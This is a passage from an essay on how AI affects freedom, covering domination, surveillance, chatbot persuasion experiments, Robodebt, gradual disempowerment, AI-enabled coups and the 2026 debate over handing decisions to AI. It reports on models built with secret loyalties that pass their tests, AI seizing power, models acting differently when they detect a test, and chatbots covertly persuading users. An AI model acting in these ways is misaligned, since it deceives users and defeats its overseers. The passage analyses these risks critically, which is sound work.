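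The argument is weakest where it moves from influence to domination. Pettit defines domination in terms of the power to interfere, and influence is much broader than interference. Friends influence each other all the time. For Pettit, interfering with an option means removing it, attaching a penalty to it or misrepresenting it, which includes manipulating how someone sees it. The earlier paper that Hamilton relies on adds that unjust interference is a "more or less intentional" attempt to worsen someone's choices. The jeweller whose advertisement ruins a proposal doesn't fit that description, because the jeweller was only trying to sell rings.

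Some of Hamilton's other comparisons have the same problem. Teenagers adjust their behaviour to Snapchat's ranking of their friendships, and academics may adjust their research to suit journals with high impact scores. Both may be bad, but if every ranking people adapt to dominates them, then exam grades dominate students too.

The argument works better for a narrower power. A company that controls a feed could deliberately bury every video criticising a government, and its users might never know what they had missed. That would count as interference on Pettit's account, and the power would matter even if the company never used it. Hamilton describes a real case in which OpenAI cut off Victor Miller's access to ChatGPT when he used it to create a chatbot candidate for mayor. This may have been sensible, but a company had removed a potential candidate from an election.

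Hamilton shows that a power to suppress or deceive can dominate people, but doesn't show that influence alone does. Hamilton concedes that recent research dispels some fears about the effects of social media, and rightly says that this doesn't settle whether an unused power exists. The companies' degree of impunity also varies. The European Union's Digital Services Act imposes some duties on them, and many platforms let users mark a post "Not Interested". That button helps users avoid unwanted posts, but it does nothing about posts the platform suppresses.

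### Consent and the freedom to leave

The libertarian answer to all this is that people choose to use these services. Kao, who criticises this view in an essay on law and platforms, describes it as holding that users accept a platform's rules voluntarily and that being able to choose another platform is enough to protect their liberty. Much of this is sensible. A restaurant can change its menu without asking anyone, and nobody thinks it dominates its customers. Pettit also treats the ability to leave as a protection, and lists laws that allow divorce among the ways to guard people against domination.

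Exit protects people less when leaving is hard. Hamilton says that to avoid Google's collection of personal data, people would have to disconnect almost entirely from the internet, even for work. Those who do leave still live under politicians whom the remaining users help to elect. *Lecture II* likewise argues that users who accept a platform's authority are also deciding for those who reject it. This argument holds even when leaving is easy, but it concerns self-government and doesn't show that a contented user who can easily leave is dominated.

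Chatbots are a harder case. When OpenAI moved users from its GPT-4o model to GPT-5 and removed the menu for choosing between models, some protested. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," said one user quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protest. The study describes a "no-option" environment in which users had no meaningful say over which models were available. They could have switched to a rival company, but it would not have had GPT-4o.

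A company does not dominate its customers merely by withdrawing a product, and it would be odd if it had to run every old model forever. Users have a stronger complaint when the company has made it hard to leave. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) cites an argument that people who cannot take their data with them find it harder to switch and have less bargaining power when prices or services change. Someone with two years of chatbot conversations about a chronic illness has much more to lose by leaving than someone who uses it for recipes, and a right to export those conversations would make leaving easier.

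App-based work is probably the clearest case. *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy* applies the republican idea to ride-hailing and food delivery, where managers use algorithms to control workers. A delivery rider who dislikes the algorithm can delete the app, but then loses the income.

### "Freedom from" and "freedom to"

Allen and colleagues think AI policy has concentrated on only half of freedom. They say existing frameworks protect "negative liberties", such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, but don't yet include "positive liberties", which let people govern their own private lives and share in governing public life. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes the two as "freedom from" and "freedom to".

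Their explanation is partly historical. Risk frameworks like the one in the EU's AI Act borrow heavily from the rules for research on human subjects, which focus on harm to individuals. Someone who volunteers for a drug trial needs protection from the researchers but doesn't expect a vote on what the laboratory studies next, whereas citizens whose schools, courts and jobs are changing because of AI might reasonably expect a vote on those changes.

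Danielle Allen's "power-sharing liberalism" gives the rights to vote, run for office and help shape society's rules the same importance as the rights that protect people from interference. It also holds that people need the material means to exercise these rights. In a piece for the Ash Center at Harvard, Allen blames decades of technocratic policymaking for eroding rights of participation. The journal version, *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (2025), makes 17 recommendations, including large investments in public goods, government staff and democracy.

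The criticism is mostly fair, although the two kinds of liberty overlap. Free speech and free association protect individuals from interference, and Pettit says they also help citizens control a government. A policy that protects speech therefore protects some participation. But it gives the public no say in decisions that companies make before an identifiable person has been harmed, such as whether to build a system that replaces most of a profession.

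Berlin's warning about rulers who speak for people's "real" selves applies less here, because giving people a vote doesn't require guessing what their real selves want. But Allen and colleagues also want technology to advance "human flourishing", and somebody has to decide what that means. Gilbert + Tobin complains that Allen and colleagues' principles can be as vague as those they criticise.

### What each meaning would require of a guardrail

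Applied to the €200 spending cap, the four meanings lead to different designs.

If freedom means non-interference, a guardrail should block no more than it must to prevent harm to others. Mill would probably reject a cap that only protects users from their own overspending, because he thought people's mistakes do less harm than letting others constrain them for their own good. On this view, users should set their own caps, and the law should concentrate on fraud.

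Non-domination requires a right of appeal. If the provider freezes a user's card, it should have to give a reason, and someone outside the company should be able to overturn the decision. The same should apply to a regulator that orders the freeze.

Autonomy requires protecting the user's judgment. The agent could show which hotels it rejected and why, and disclose any commission. Hamilton similarly wants recommendations to be easy to override and to come with explanations that users can read. Green worries about dependence, which suggests that people should also be able to book the holiday themselves.

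Collective self-government requires that legislators be able to reverse their decisions in practice, whether by changing the cap or by withdrawing permission for such agents altogether. If shops and banks stopped dealing directly with human customers, a vote to ban shopping agents would leave people unable to buy food.

These requirements can conflict. Explanations and confirmation screens protect judgment, but they get in the way of a user who just wants the groceries ordered. A right of appeal gives users some power over the provider, but it may also delay blocking a fraudulent payment.

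Whether guardrails can avoid reducing freedom at all also depends on which meaning is used. Jeremy Bentham held that every coercive law takes away some liberty. If freedom is non-interference, Bentham was right, and supporters of a guardrail can claim at most that it prevents more interference than it causes. Pettit rejects Bentham's view, arguing that people who share control of a law are not dominated by it. A government could therefore keep a promise that its guardrails will leave people free in Pettit's sense, even though a user who wanted to spend €300 still could not.

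## How AI reduces freedom in practice

Many of the ways AI reduces freedom are harder to notice than a spending cap, which visibly blocks a payment. A government can use AI to read someone's messages, or a chatbot can reinforce a false suspicion, without the person ever finding out. Such losses are hard to measure, and the evidence for them ranges from large randomised experiments to arguments about the future.

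### Surveillance without watchers

Governments have long been able to collect more information than they can review. Suppose a city has 10,000 cameras, which record 240,000 hours of video a day. If each officer watched one screen for an eight-hour shift, the city would need 30,000 officers to watch it all. Because that would cost too much, the police mostly look at recordings after a crime and leave everyone else alone.

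Software that recognises faces, transcribes calls and summarises messages removes most of the cost of analysing surveillance data. A government can then search everything it has collected for, say, people who attended two protests and complained about the president. Once people know this, some will stay away from the next protest even if no officer ever contacts them.

Freedom House, an American non-profit that scores countries on their freedoms, found in 2023 that AI makes surveillance and censorship faster and cheaper (Taipei Times, 2023). *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), its yearly survey of internet freedom, reports a 16th consecutive year of decline. Between June 2025 and May 2026, conditions worsened in 16 of the 38 countries assessed and improved in eight. Democracies were also affected, as Freedom House had found a year earlier that conditions had worsened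 in half of the 18 countries with a "Free" internet.

These figures do not measure how much of the decline is due to AI. The decline began long before chatbots, and in Iran, the worst case of the past year, the authorities used a cruder method, cutting most of the population off from the internet for about 88 days. Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026), which covers freedom in general, attributes the decline to military coups, violence against protesters and attacks on constitutional safeguards. The internet survey also dropped 34 countries this year, so its totals are hard to compare with earlier ones.

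Ten of the 38 countries have proposed, passed or introduced laws that make social media platforms and similar services check users' ages. Platforms can comply by using AI to estimate a user's age from a face scan or online behaviour, or by asking for an identity document. The checks are a guardrail meant for children, but adults have to go through them too. A breach at a contractor for the chat platform Discord may have exposed 70,000 photographs of identity documents. In Turkey, people routinely go to prison for what they post. A bill there would run the checks through a government portal and tie every account to a real name, which would let the state identify its critics.

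### Persuasion

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began telling users who had asked about baseball or sinus treatments about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. This was crude, but it illustrated the more serious possibility that a company could tilt millions of conversations in the same direction by changing one hidden instruction. Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can also answer each reader's objections for as long as the reader keeps typing.

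*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that tested how well language models can change people's political views. The experiments used 19 models and 707 political issues, and collected 76,977 responses from British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after chatting for about nine minutes with a model instructed to change their minds. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

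Conversations with AI moved people's opinions by 9.4 points on average. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them by an estimated 15.9 points, and by an estimated 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. About 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month.

Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point to chatbots' persuasiveness, although many people had feared that chatbots would persuade by exploiting personal data. Filling the conversation with factual claims worked much better. People who change their minds after learning something true have not lost any autonomy, but in the most persuasive set-ups about 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims do not seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up,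 it made more false claims without becoming significantly more persuasive.

Extra training also made a small open-weight model at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. Guardrails at the largest companies would not stop a political group from training such a model on its own computers.

Opinions about candidates seem harder to move. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the candidate the model supported rose by two or three points out of 100, which Vargiu and Nai note is still more than political advertising usually achieves.

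Chatbots can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two British experiments. In the second, a short conversation with a chatbot raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. The chatbot mostly persuaded people who already supported the cause to sign, as a good canvasser would.

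All these studies paid people to sit through an argument. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary life. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Others used the normal version, and some of these had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

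Eight weeks of secret persuasion by a chatbot moved opinions on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the secret persuasion shifted answers by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance, and the open conversation shifted them by about 21. The secret persuasion had little effect mainly because people rarely talked about anything relevant. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants in the secret group never encountered the subject. The message was also weak when it did come up, since participants whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded.

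The secret group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder would probably lose more users. DiGiuseppe and Robison also found, in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), that people are less persuaded by a chatbot they suspect of political bias.

This is the best evidence so far on secret persuasion, and it should lower most people's estimate of the danger. But the participants knew they were in a study, and the chatbot had only a restrained instruction. Hackenburg and Tappin's experiments suggest that a company could make a chatbot much more persuasive with special training. An effect of one percentage point, if real, could also decide a close election.

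### Dependence and loss of judgment

Secret persuasion is difficult because the chatbot has to wait for an opportunity. Users provide one when they ask a chatbot what to believe or what to do about their marriage.

Suppose a woman suspects that her colleagues are plotting against her and asks a chatbot whether she is right. Companies train chatbots partly on users' ratings, and people tend to rate answers more highly when they agree with them, so the chatbot may tell her she has good reason to worry. That makes her next suspicion easier to believe, and she asks about that too. After a few weeks, she may stop raising the subject with friends, who would have disagreed.

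*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, looked for such patterns in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, Claude models rather than people read the conversations. The models rated, from none to severe, the risk that a conversation would leave the user with false beliefs and the risk that the user was handing over moral judgments, or decisions and actions that ought to reflect their own values.

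A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in only 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300, and severe forms of the other two risks were rarer. But at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. The risks were more common in conversations about personal matters. When moderate cases are included, at least one of the risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development.

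The study found signs of actual harm, not just risk. Users appeared to have adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some had sent a partner or relative a message written by Claude, then immediately regretted it.

Users' ratings make the problem harder to fix, because people gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that carried these risks. They also rated conversations above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, but below average when they had acted on Claude's words and regretted it. People seem to notice when they have sent a message they shouldn't have, but not when they have adopted a false belief. A company that trains its chatbot to please users will therefore get little warning about false beliefs.

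In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate, the risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear. Claude may have changed, its users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

The study covers one company's chatbot and looks at each conversation separately, so it may miss harm that builds up over months or that users never mention. Its check on the ratings was also rather loose. Claude's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so a program that rated every conversation "mild" would also be within one level on all but the severe ones. Friends, horoscopes and internet forums also confirm people's suspicions, and the study had no comparison group to show whether Claude's users would have been better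 off without it.

People can rely on a machine without losing freedom. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but can still go wherever they want using GPS. Losing the ability to decide whether to leave a partner would be much more serious, because no device can supply the person's own view of what matters in a relationship.

### Decisions that nobody checks

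People cannot ignore a welfare office's decisions the way they can ignore a chatbot's advice. When an office automates these decisions, it can issue them faster than its staff can check them, and the people affected have to find the mistakes.

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia used software to calculate welfare debts under a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office held figures for the whole year. Suppose a man earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost his job, and correctly claimed benefits for the second half. The software would divide his income by 26 and count him as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which he had earned nothing. It would then treat his income as under-reported and calculate a debt.

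Before the scheme, staff would normally have investigated such a mismatch. Now the man had to disprove the debt himself, perhaps with payslips from several years earlier, and if he did not reply, it stood. He could appeal, and some people won their appeals, but the department kept using the same method on everyone else. In 2019, the government conceded in court that averaging alone was not a lawful basis for a debt. By then it had wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. A royal commission later called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

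Robodebt had an appeal process, but each successful appeal corrected one debt and left the method of calculating debts in place. The right to appeal is therefore not enough to free people from domination in Pettit's sense; someone must also be able to stop the method.

The software in this case did simple division, and a modern AI system might well have detected that the man had lost his job. But a lawyer would find it much harder to explain to a tribunal what is wrong with a neural network's risk score than why dividing by 26 is wrong. One scandal also doesn't show how often automated decisions go wrong, or whether overworked officials would have done better.

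Hamilton reports that Sparks and Jayaram, who deny that algorithms can dominate anyone, also think automation could protect people from officials. Software that applies a rule leaves less room for an official's discretion, and hunger or a bad mood can't make its decisions harsher. But they say that if a bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans, its customers must be able to challenge the decisions, which may otherwise simply reflect the wishes of whoever designed the algorithm.

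### Losing collective power slowly

The victims of Robodebt could sue, vote and talk to journalists, and the government eventually repaid them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that ordinary people may lose this kind of power even if no AI system rebels and nobody plans to take it away.

One argument starts from the claim that governments and economies serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because institutions depend on people's work and thinking. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A government that lives on taxes from workers has a selfish reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content.

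Suppose AI systems become better and cheaper than people at most work. A company that keeps humans in charge will lose business to one that does not, so even reluctant managers will replace people with AI. As wages shrink, people have less influence as consumers, and strikes achieve nothing because employers no longer need the workers. The state comes to rely on taxes on AI profits and has much less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies made rich by AI can spend some of the money on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse.

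In the milder version of this future, people live comfortably, perhaps on government payments, but have little say in what the economy is for. In the worse version, people struggle to afford necessities because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could even end in human extinction, and say nobody has a plausible plan for preventing it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this story leaves out resistance. Every change in the story reinforces the next, and people slide towards disaster without forming a serious opposition. Historically, new technologies have provoked movements, bans and political conflict. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. People may react strongly to AI well before it can replace them, simply because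 they expect it to.

Recent events support this up to a point. A mass uprising in Bangladesh removed Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina in August 2024, and Vesteinsson reports that the country has since made the largest gains in internet freedom two years running. In Iran, by contrast, the authorities responded to the protests of January 2026 by killing thousands of people and shutting down the internet for 20 days.

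Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist. They reply that the pressures reinforce one another. For example, a state trying to protect workers would face lobbying by the companies replacing them. They could reply more strongly that past movements succeeded when employers needed workers and governments needed soldiers and taxpayers, conditions they argue will change. Jedlička's objection is therefore convincing about the next few years, while people still have that leverage, but less so about a later period when they may not. The objection gives governments a reason to act early but does not show that they will.

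If AI reduces freedom gradually, it is hard to write guardrails to prevent it. Each step, such as a firm replacing its accountants with AI, is legal and often sensible, so there is no single act to forbid.

### Losing it suddenly

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes a faster route, which Davidson also discusses in the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Someone who wants to seize a country normally needs many helpers, including soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running. Any of them can refuse, and that prospect deters many would-be dictators. If AI systems can do these jobs, a small group may no longer need anyone else's cooperation.

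The paper describes several ways this could happen. A head of government could insist that military AI systems obey one person instead of the law. Engineers could build a secret loyalty into a model, which would pass its tests, spread through the government and act on that loyalty later. Or a few people at a leading company could keep a much more capable model to themselves and use it to plan, hack and persuade on a scale no rival could match.

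No coup of this kind has happened, so the case for worrying rests on reasoning alone. It depends on the assumptions that AI will be able to replace soldiers and officials, that governments will let it do so before anyone has checked whom it obeys, and that courts, opposition parties and rival companies will not have comparable systems. Any of these assumptions could prove false, and a country could deliberately make some of them false, for instance by keeping people in charge of its weapons.

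The plotters would also have to trust their AI. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argues that people who used AI to seize power could not easily use other humans to control it, which would make it very easy for a disobedient system to take power for itself. This risk might deter careful plotters, but reckless ones could still leave the country ruled by an AI system that nobody chose.

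Unlike gradual disempowerment, a coup involves acts that a law can forbid, such as building a secret loyalty into a model, though these acts would be hard to detect.

### How AI makes people freer

AI also gives people freedom they did not have before. A blind person can photograph a letter from the bank and have an AI system read it aloud and answer questions about it. A deaf person can follow a meeting through live captions. An immigrant can write to a landlord in a language they barely speak. Someone who receives a demand for money like those under Robodebt can ask a chatbot what the calculation means and get help drafting an appeal, without first finding a lawyer.

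Berlin would not have counted all of these as gains in freedom, because nobody was obstructing the blind person. But they are clearly gains in autonomy, since people who can read their own letters depend less on others and can make their own decisions. The appeal also gives its writer some power in dealing with an office that would otherwise have it all.

AI could also benefit self-government. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* notes that language models can gather public information on demand, adapt it to what the voter already knows and work in dozens of languages. It warns that they also produce confident-sounding falsehoods and have political biases, so a voter who relies on one may be worse informed than before.

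Some of the benefits have experimental support. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave some participants in heated online political conversations an AI assistant that suggested ways to phrase their messages, which they could accept, edit or ignore. Their partners reported better conversations, and both sides became more willing to let opponents express their views. Unlike in the persuasion experiments, nobody's position on the policy changed.

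Even deliberate persuasion can help, because people who stop believing a conspiracy theory about their government are better able to judge what it is doing. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, a larger effect than their own open conversation about basic income had.

It is hard to say whether the gains outweigh the losses, partly because they go to different people. A programmer who uses a chatbot to find errors in code saves time and risks little. Someone who asks it every evening whether a partner is lying may lose a lot. Governments can also take the gains away from everyone at once. By May 2026, Iranians could buy an "Internet Pro" package to reach the global internet and any AI service on it. The package cost five times as much as an ordinary connection, and subscribers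 had to agree to surveillance.

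## Whether people should hand decisions to AI that decides better

People sometimes give up decisions voluntarily, as a passenger does by getting into a driverless taxi. This differs from a government cutting off Iranians' internet without their consent. Giving up the decision seems sensible if the car drives better than the passenger would, and some people in the AI industry expect the same reasoning to apply to much larger decisions. They call giving these decisions to AI "handover", and the case for it has three premises.

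1. In some field, AI reliably makes better decisions than people do.
2. Whoever reliably makes better decisions in a field should make them.
3. Handing over those decisions is safe.

If all three hold in a field, people should let AI decide there. The argument isn't limited to driving. Teslo (2026) quotes a version by the blogger Scott Alexander in *Handing over humanity* that covers everything. If people built a "godlike AI" and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning it wanted what is good for them, Alexander would let it "choose its own direction for itself and for humanity".

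Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reports that supporters of handing control to AI think refusing becomes irrational, or even unethical, once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person. This argument has moral force, because a hospital that kept humans in charge of diagnosis and lost more patients as a result would struggle to explain that choice to the patients' families.

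### The dispute of November 2026

Dean Ball, who heads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, thinks most of the industry already expects a handover to AI. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) is a version of a lecture Ball gave at Harvard in October, which is summarised in the Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball says people in the industry assume that AI will surpass human intelligence and take increasing control of companies and governments. They don't all think this is good, but they "share the intuition that it is inevitable". Ball rejects this view, saying, "I despise the silent consensus."

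A week after the essay appeared, Mills wrote on the news site Axios that it was common inside Anthropic to favour surrendering some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. According to people familiar with the company's internal discussions, some employees agreed that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to such systems. Mills linked the view to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that where lives or safety are at stake, people will "really want to turn it over" to AI. In the article, Anthropic replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

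Rival executives had attacked the idea for weeks without naming Anthropic. On 22 November, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Earlier that month, Sam Altman had said that if curing cancer meant losing "all agency and control and voice in the future", that was "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

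Amodei answered Axios the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that he opposes letting AI govern people. He considers it clearly desirable in many cases to let AI carry out a task from start to finish, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, though he called his view of such automation mixed. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Axios stood by its report and that a spokesperson told Newsweek it "speaks for itself".

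The denial and the report can both be true, because Amodei was describing his own view and Axios's sources were mostly describing his employees'. His record mostly supports him. According to the article, he expects people to want to "stay in charge" of many decisions, even ones they would make worse than AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with his other public statements. But in a 2024 essay Amodei also imagined, as one possible future, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, which almost anyone would call governing. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that one can reasonably infer support for handover from such passages, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit.

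Nobody has good figures on how common the view is. Williams cites an estimate by Teslo, not a survey, that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. The alignment researcher Jan Leike rejects Ball's description of a silent consensus altogether.

"Free will" was a poor name for what was at stake, since a passenger in a driverless taxi can still decide to get out. The stated positions of Altman and Amodei are closer than the quarrel suggests. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea" and that Amodei used the same phrase for handing governance to AI. Amodei complained that his rivals repeat slogans about human control without changing their products.

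His distinction has a gap, because some tasks are also ways of governing people. Calculating welfare debts is one, as Australia's Robodebt scheme showed when it sent people false demands for repayment. If AI may do any task from start to finish, it can end up governing without anyone having decided that it should.

### What Waymo's numbers settle

Supporters of handing decisions to AI cite driving most often, and the evidence there is unusually good. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, analysed more than 270 million miles that its cars had driven without a human driver up to June 2026. It found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo has a commercial interest in this result, but even if the true crash rate were twice as high as it found, its cars would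 still have 64% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. According to Fortune, several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets. A safety measure that counts only injury crashes would treat all these trips as successes.

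The numbers are strong evidence for letting people ride in driverless cars. Some supporters of handover go further and say it is logical for humans to drive far less, "if at all". A ban on human driving would need more evidence. The human average includes people who drive drunk or while texting, and a careful driver may be much safer than that average, so banning careful drivers would take away their choice for a smaller benefit. Waymo's results are also weak evidence of how driverless cars would perform on a mountain road in a snowstorm.

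Still, the freedom to drive is hard to defend on Mill's harm principle, because bad drivers kill other people. If driverless cars eventually became as safe everywhere as they are where Waymo operates, keeping human drivers would mean accepting many avoidable injuries, often to pedestrians who never chose the risk. A legislature could reasonably respond by making the driving test harder or closing city centres to human drivers, while leaving other roads open to people who pass the test.

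California could take driverless cars off its freeways overnight because many people there could still drive. If all its residents had given up their licences thirty years earlier, the state would have had to leave the cars running or stop the traffic.

### Goals that are hard to measure

Few important decisions are like driving, where nearly everyone agrees that a crash is bad and cars make so many trips that researchers can compare crash rates.

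Suppose an AI system chooses cancer treatments and its patients live longer, on average, than those whose doctors choose. One patient would rather have four good months and dance at a daughter's wedding than have nine months of nausea, which is a bad choice if the measure is length of survival, as it is for the system.

A supporter of handover can reply that the patient should tell the system about the wedding. This is a good reply, but the patient then still decides what the treatment is for, and the AI works out how to achieve it. That hands over much less than Alexander proposes, and it is roughly what a good doctor does already. The reply also assumes that patients know what they want before they compare the options, but many people find out by comparing them.

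It is also hard to show that AI "reliably" makes better public decisions, because that requires comparing the outcomes of many similar decisions. A country adopts a new constitution perhaps once in a century, and nobody can rerun the century with a different one. An AI system might be very good at such choices, but its record with cars or tumours would be weak evidence of that. Teslo makes the same complaint about Alexander's proposal, saying it is unclear how anyone could determine that a godlike AI is benevolent. Alexander's argument depends mostly on that condition, which is hard to test because some models already behave differently when they detect a test.

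### Whether the better decider should decide

Even if an AI system does decide better, it may not be entitled to decide. A neighbour with excellent taste has no right to choose my furniture, and a brilliant economist who lost an election has no right to set taxes.

The philosopher John Danaher calls rule by algorithm "algocracy". In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he argues that good results are not enough to make public decisions legitimate, because the people who live under those decisions should also be able to understand and take part in them. A complex algorithm can make both impossible even when it works well. Danaher builds on an older debate about whether the wisest citizens should rule. The objection that knowing the right answer does not give them authority over other people also applies to AI.

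Democracies already give a lot of power to experts whom few voters understand. Central bankers set interest rates, and most citizens could not check their reasoning. But central bankers have to explain themselves to people who can check it, and a parliament can change their instructions or replace them. This precedent supports letting AI do expert work under a mandate that people set and can withdraw, but not letting AI choose the mandate.

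Private decisions can also be worth making yourself, even if AI would make them better. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, describes a friend who used Claude to optimise a computer-assisted speedrun of the game Pokémon Blue. The friend had never run the game, but set a world record after a couple of days of prompting. Most people who attempt speedruns, however, want to find the tricks themselves, just as they want to work out for themselves how to raise a child or what to say in a eulogy.

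This objection has limits, as hardly anyone finds meaning in choosing between electricity tariffs. People also differ, and someone who hates cooking may be glad to stop planning meals. So the value of deciding is a good reason to let people choose which decisions to hand over, but a poor reason to stop them from handing over the ones they don't care about. It also counts for little when the decision mainly affects somebody else, as when a surgeon loves operating but an AI would be less likely to make a mistake that harms the patient.

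### Blame and lost skills

If an official wrongly refuses a benefit, the claimant can ask why, a manager can discipline the official, and voters can remove the minister. When an AI system makes the same mistake, each person involved may be able to blame the software.

Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, proposes a remedy called "bounded legibility". When AI systems take high-stakes actions that affect bystanders' bodies or property, someone must be able to trace those actions to a responsible human or an organisation that humans control. For driving, this could work better than the present system, because a large company can compensate an injured pedestrian more easily than an uninsured drunk driver can. But tracing an action to a company doesn't reveal the reasons for it, which a welfare claimant needs to appeal a decision. Tracing also requires records, which reduce privacy.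 Ball wants people to be able to use AI anonymously in many settings and admits that this is in tension with traceability.

A slower problem is that people lose skills they don't use. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September. Its engineers can no doubt still program, but they are getting less practice, and the people the company hires in five years may have had very little. Meanwhile, the codebase keeps growing. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 20 years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore", because systems such as finance will be too complicated to understand.

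People have given up many skills, such as long division, with little regret. A society doesn't need everyone to keep a skill, only enough people to take over when something breaks. That number depends on how many systems fail at once. Doctors from elsewhere can help if one hospital's diagnostic system breaks down, but if every hospital uses the same model and somebody finds a dangerous fault in it, they will all need doctors at the same time.

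### When many small handovers add up

Suppose a town council uses AI to plan bus routes. The buses improve, so the council lets AI draft the budget, then answer residents' complaints, then summarise those complaints for councillors. Each change saves money and nobody objects. After ten years, the councillors can still reject the AI's budget, but they would not know what to put in its place.

Competition pushes organisations the same way, as in the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, posting as "roon", who says that organisations converge on "giving more of oneself" to the machines, whatever their original goal.

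Ball replies that people have overestimated how fast this happens. According to The Harvard Crimson, he argued that if believers in the silent consensus had been told five or ten years ago what today's AI can do, they would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is a fair point against confident timetables, but weaker evidence that people will stay in charge, because firms often take years to reorganise around a new technology. Ball concedes that if autonomous AI companies start to beat human ones, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window".

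Mowshowitz's harsher answer to people who reject handover is that they have no plan. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, for example, wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor AI and by keeping well-behaved systems ahead of dangerous ones. By Mowshowitz's account, this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set or implement one. The only alternative Mowshowitz considers no worse than handover is not building superintelligent AI at all. Mowshowitz may be right about superintelligence, which by definition would outperform the people supervising it, but the town council has easier options, such as writing its own budget every other year.

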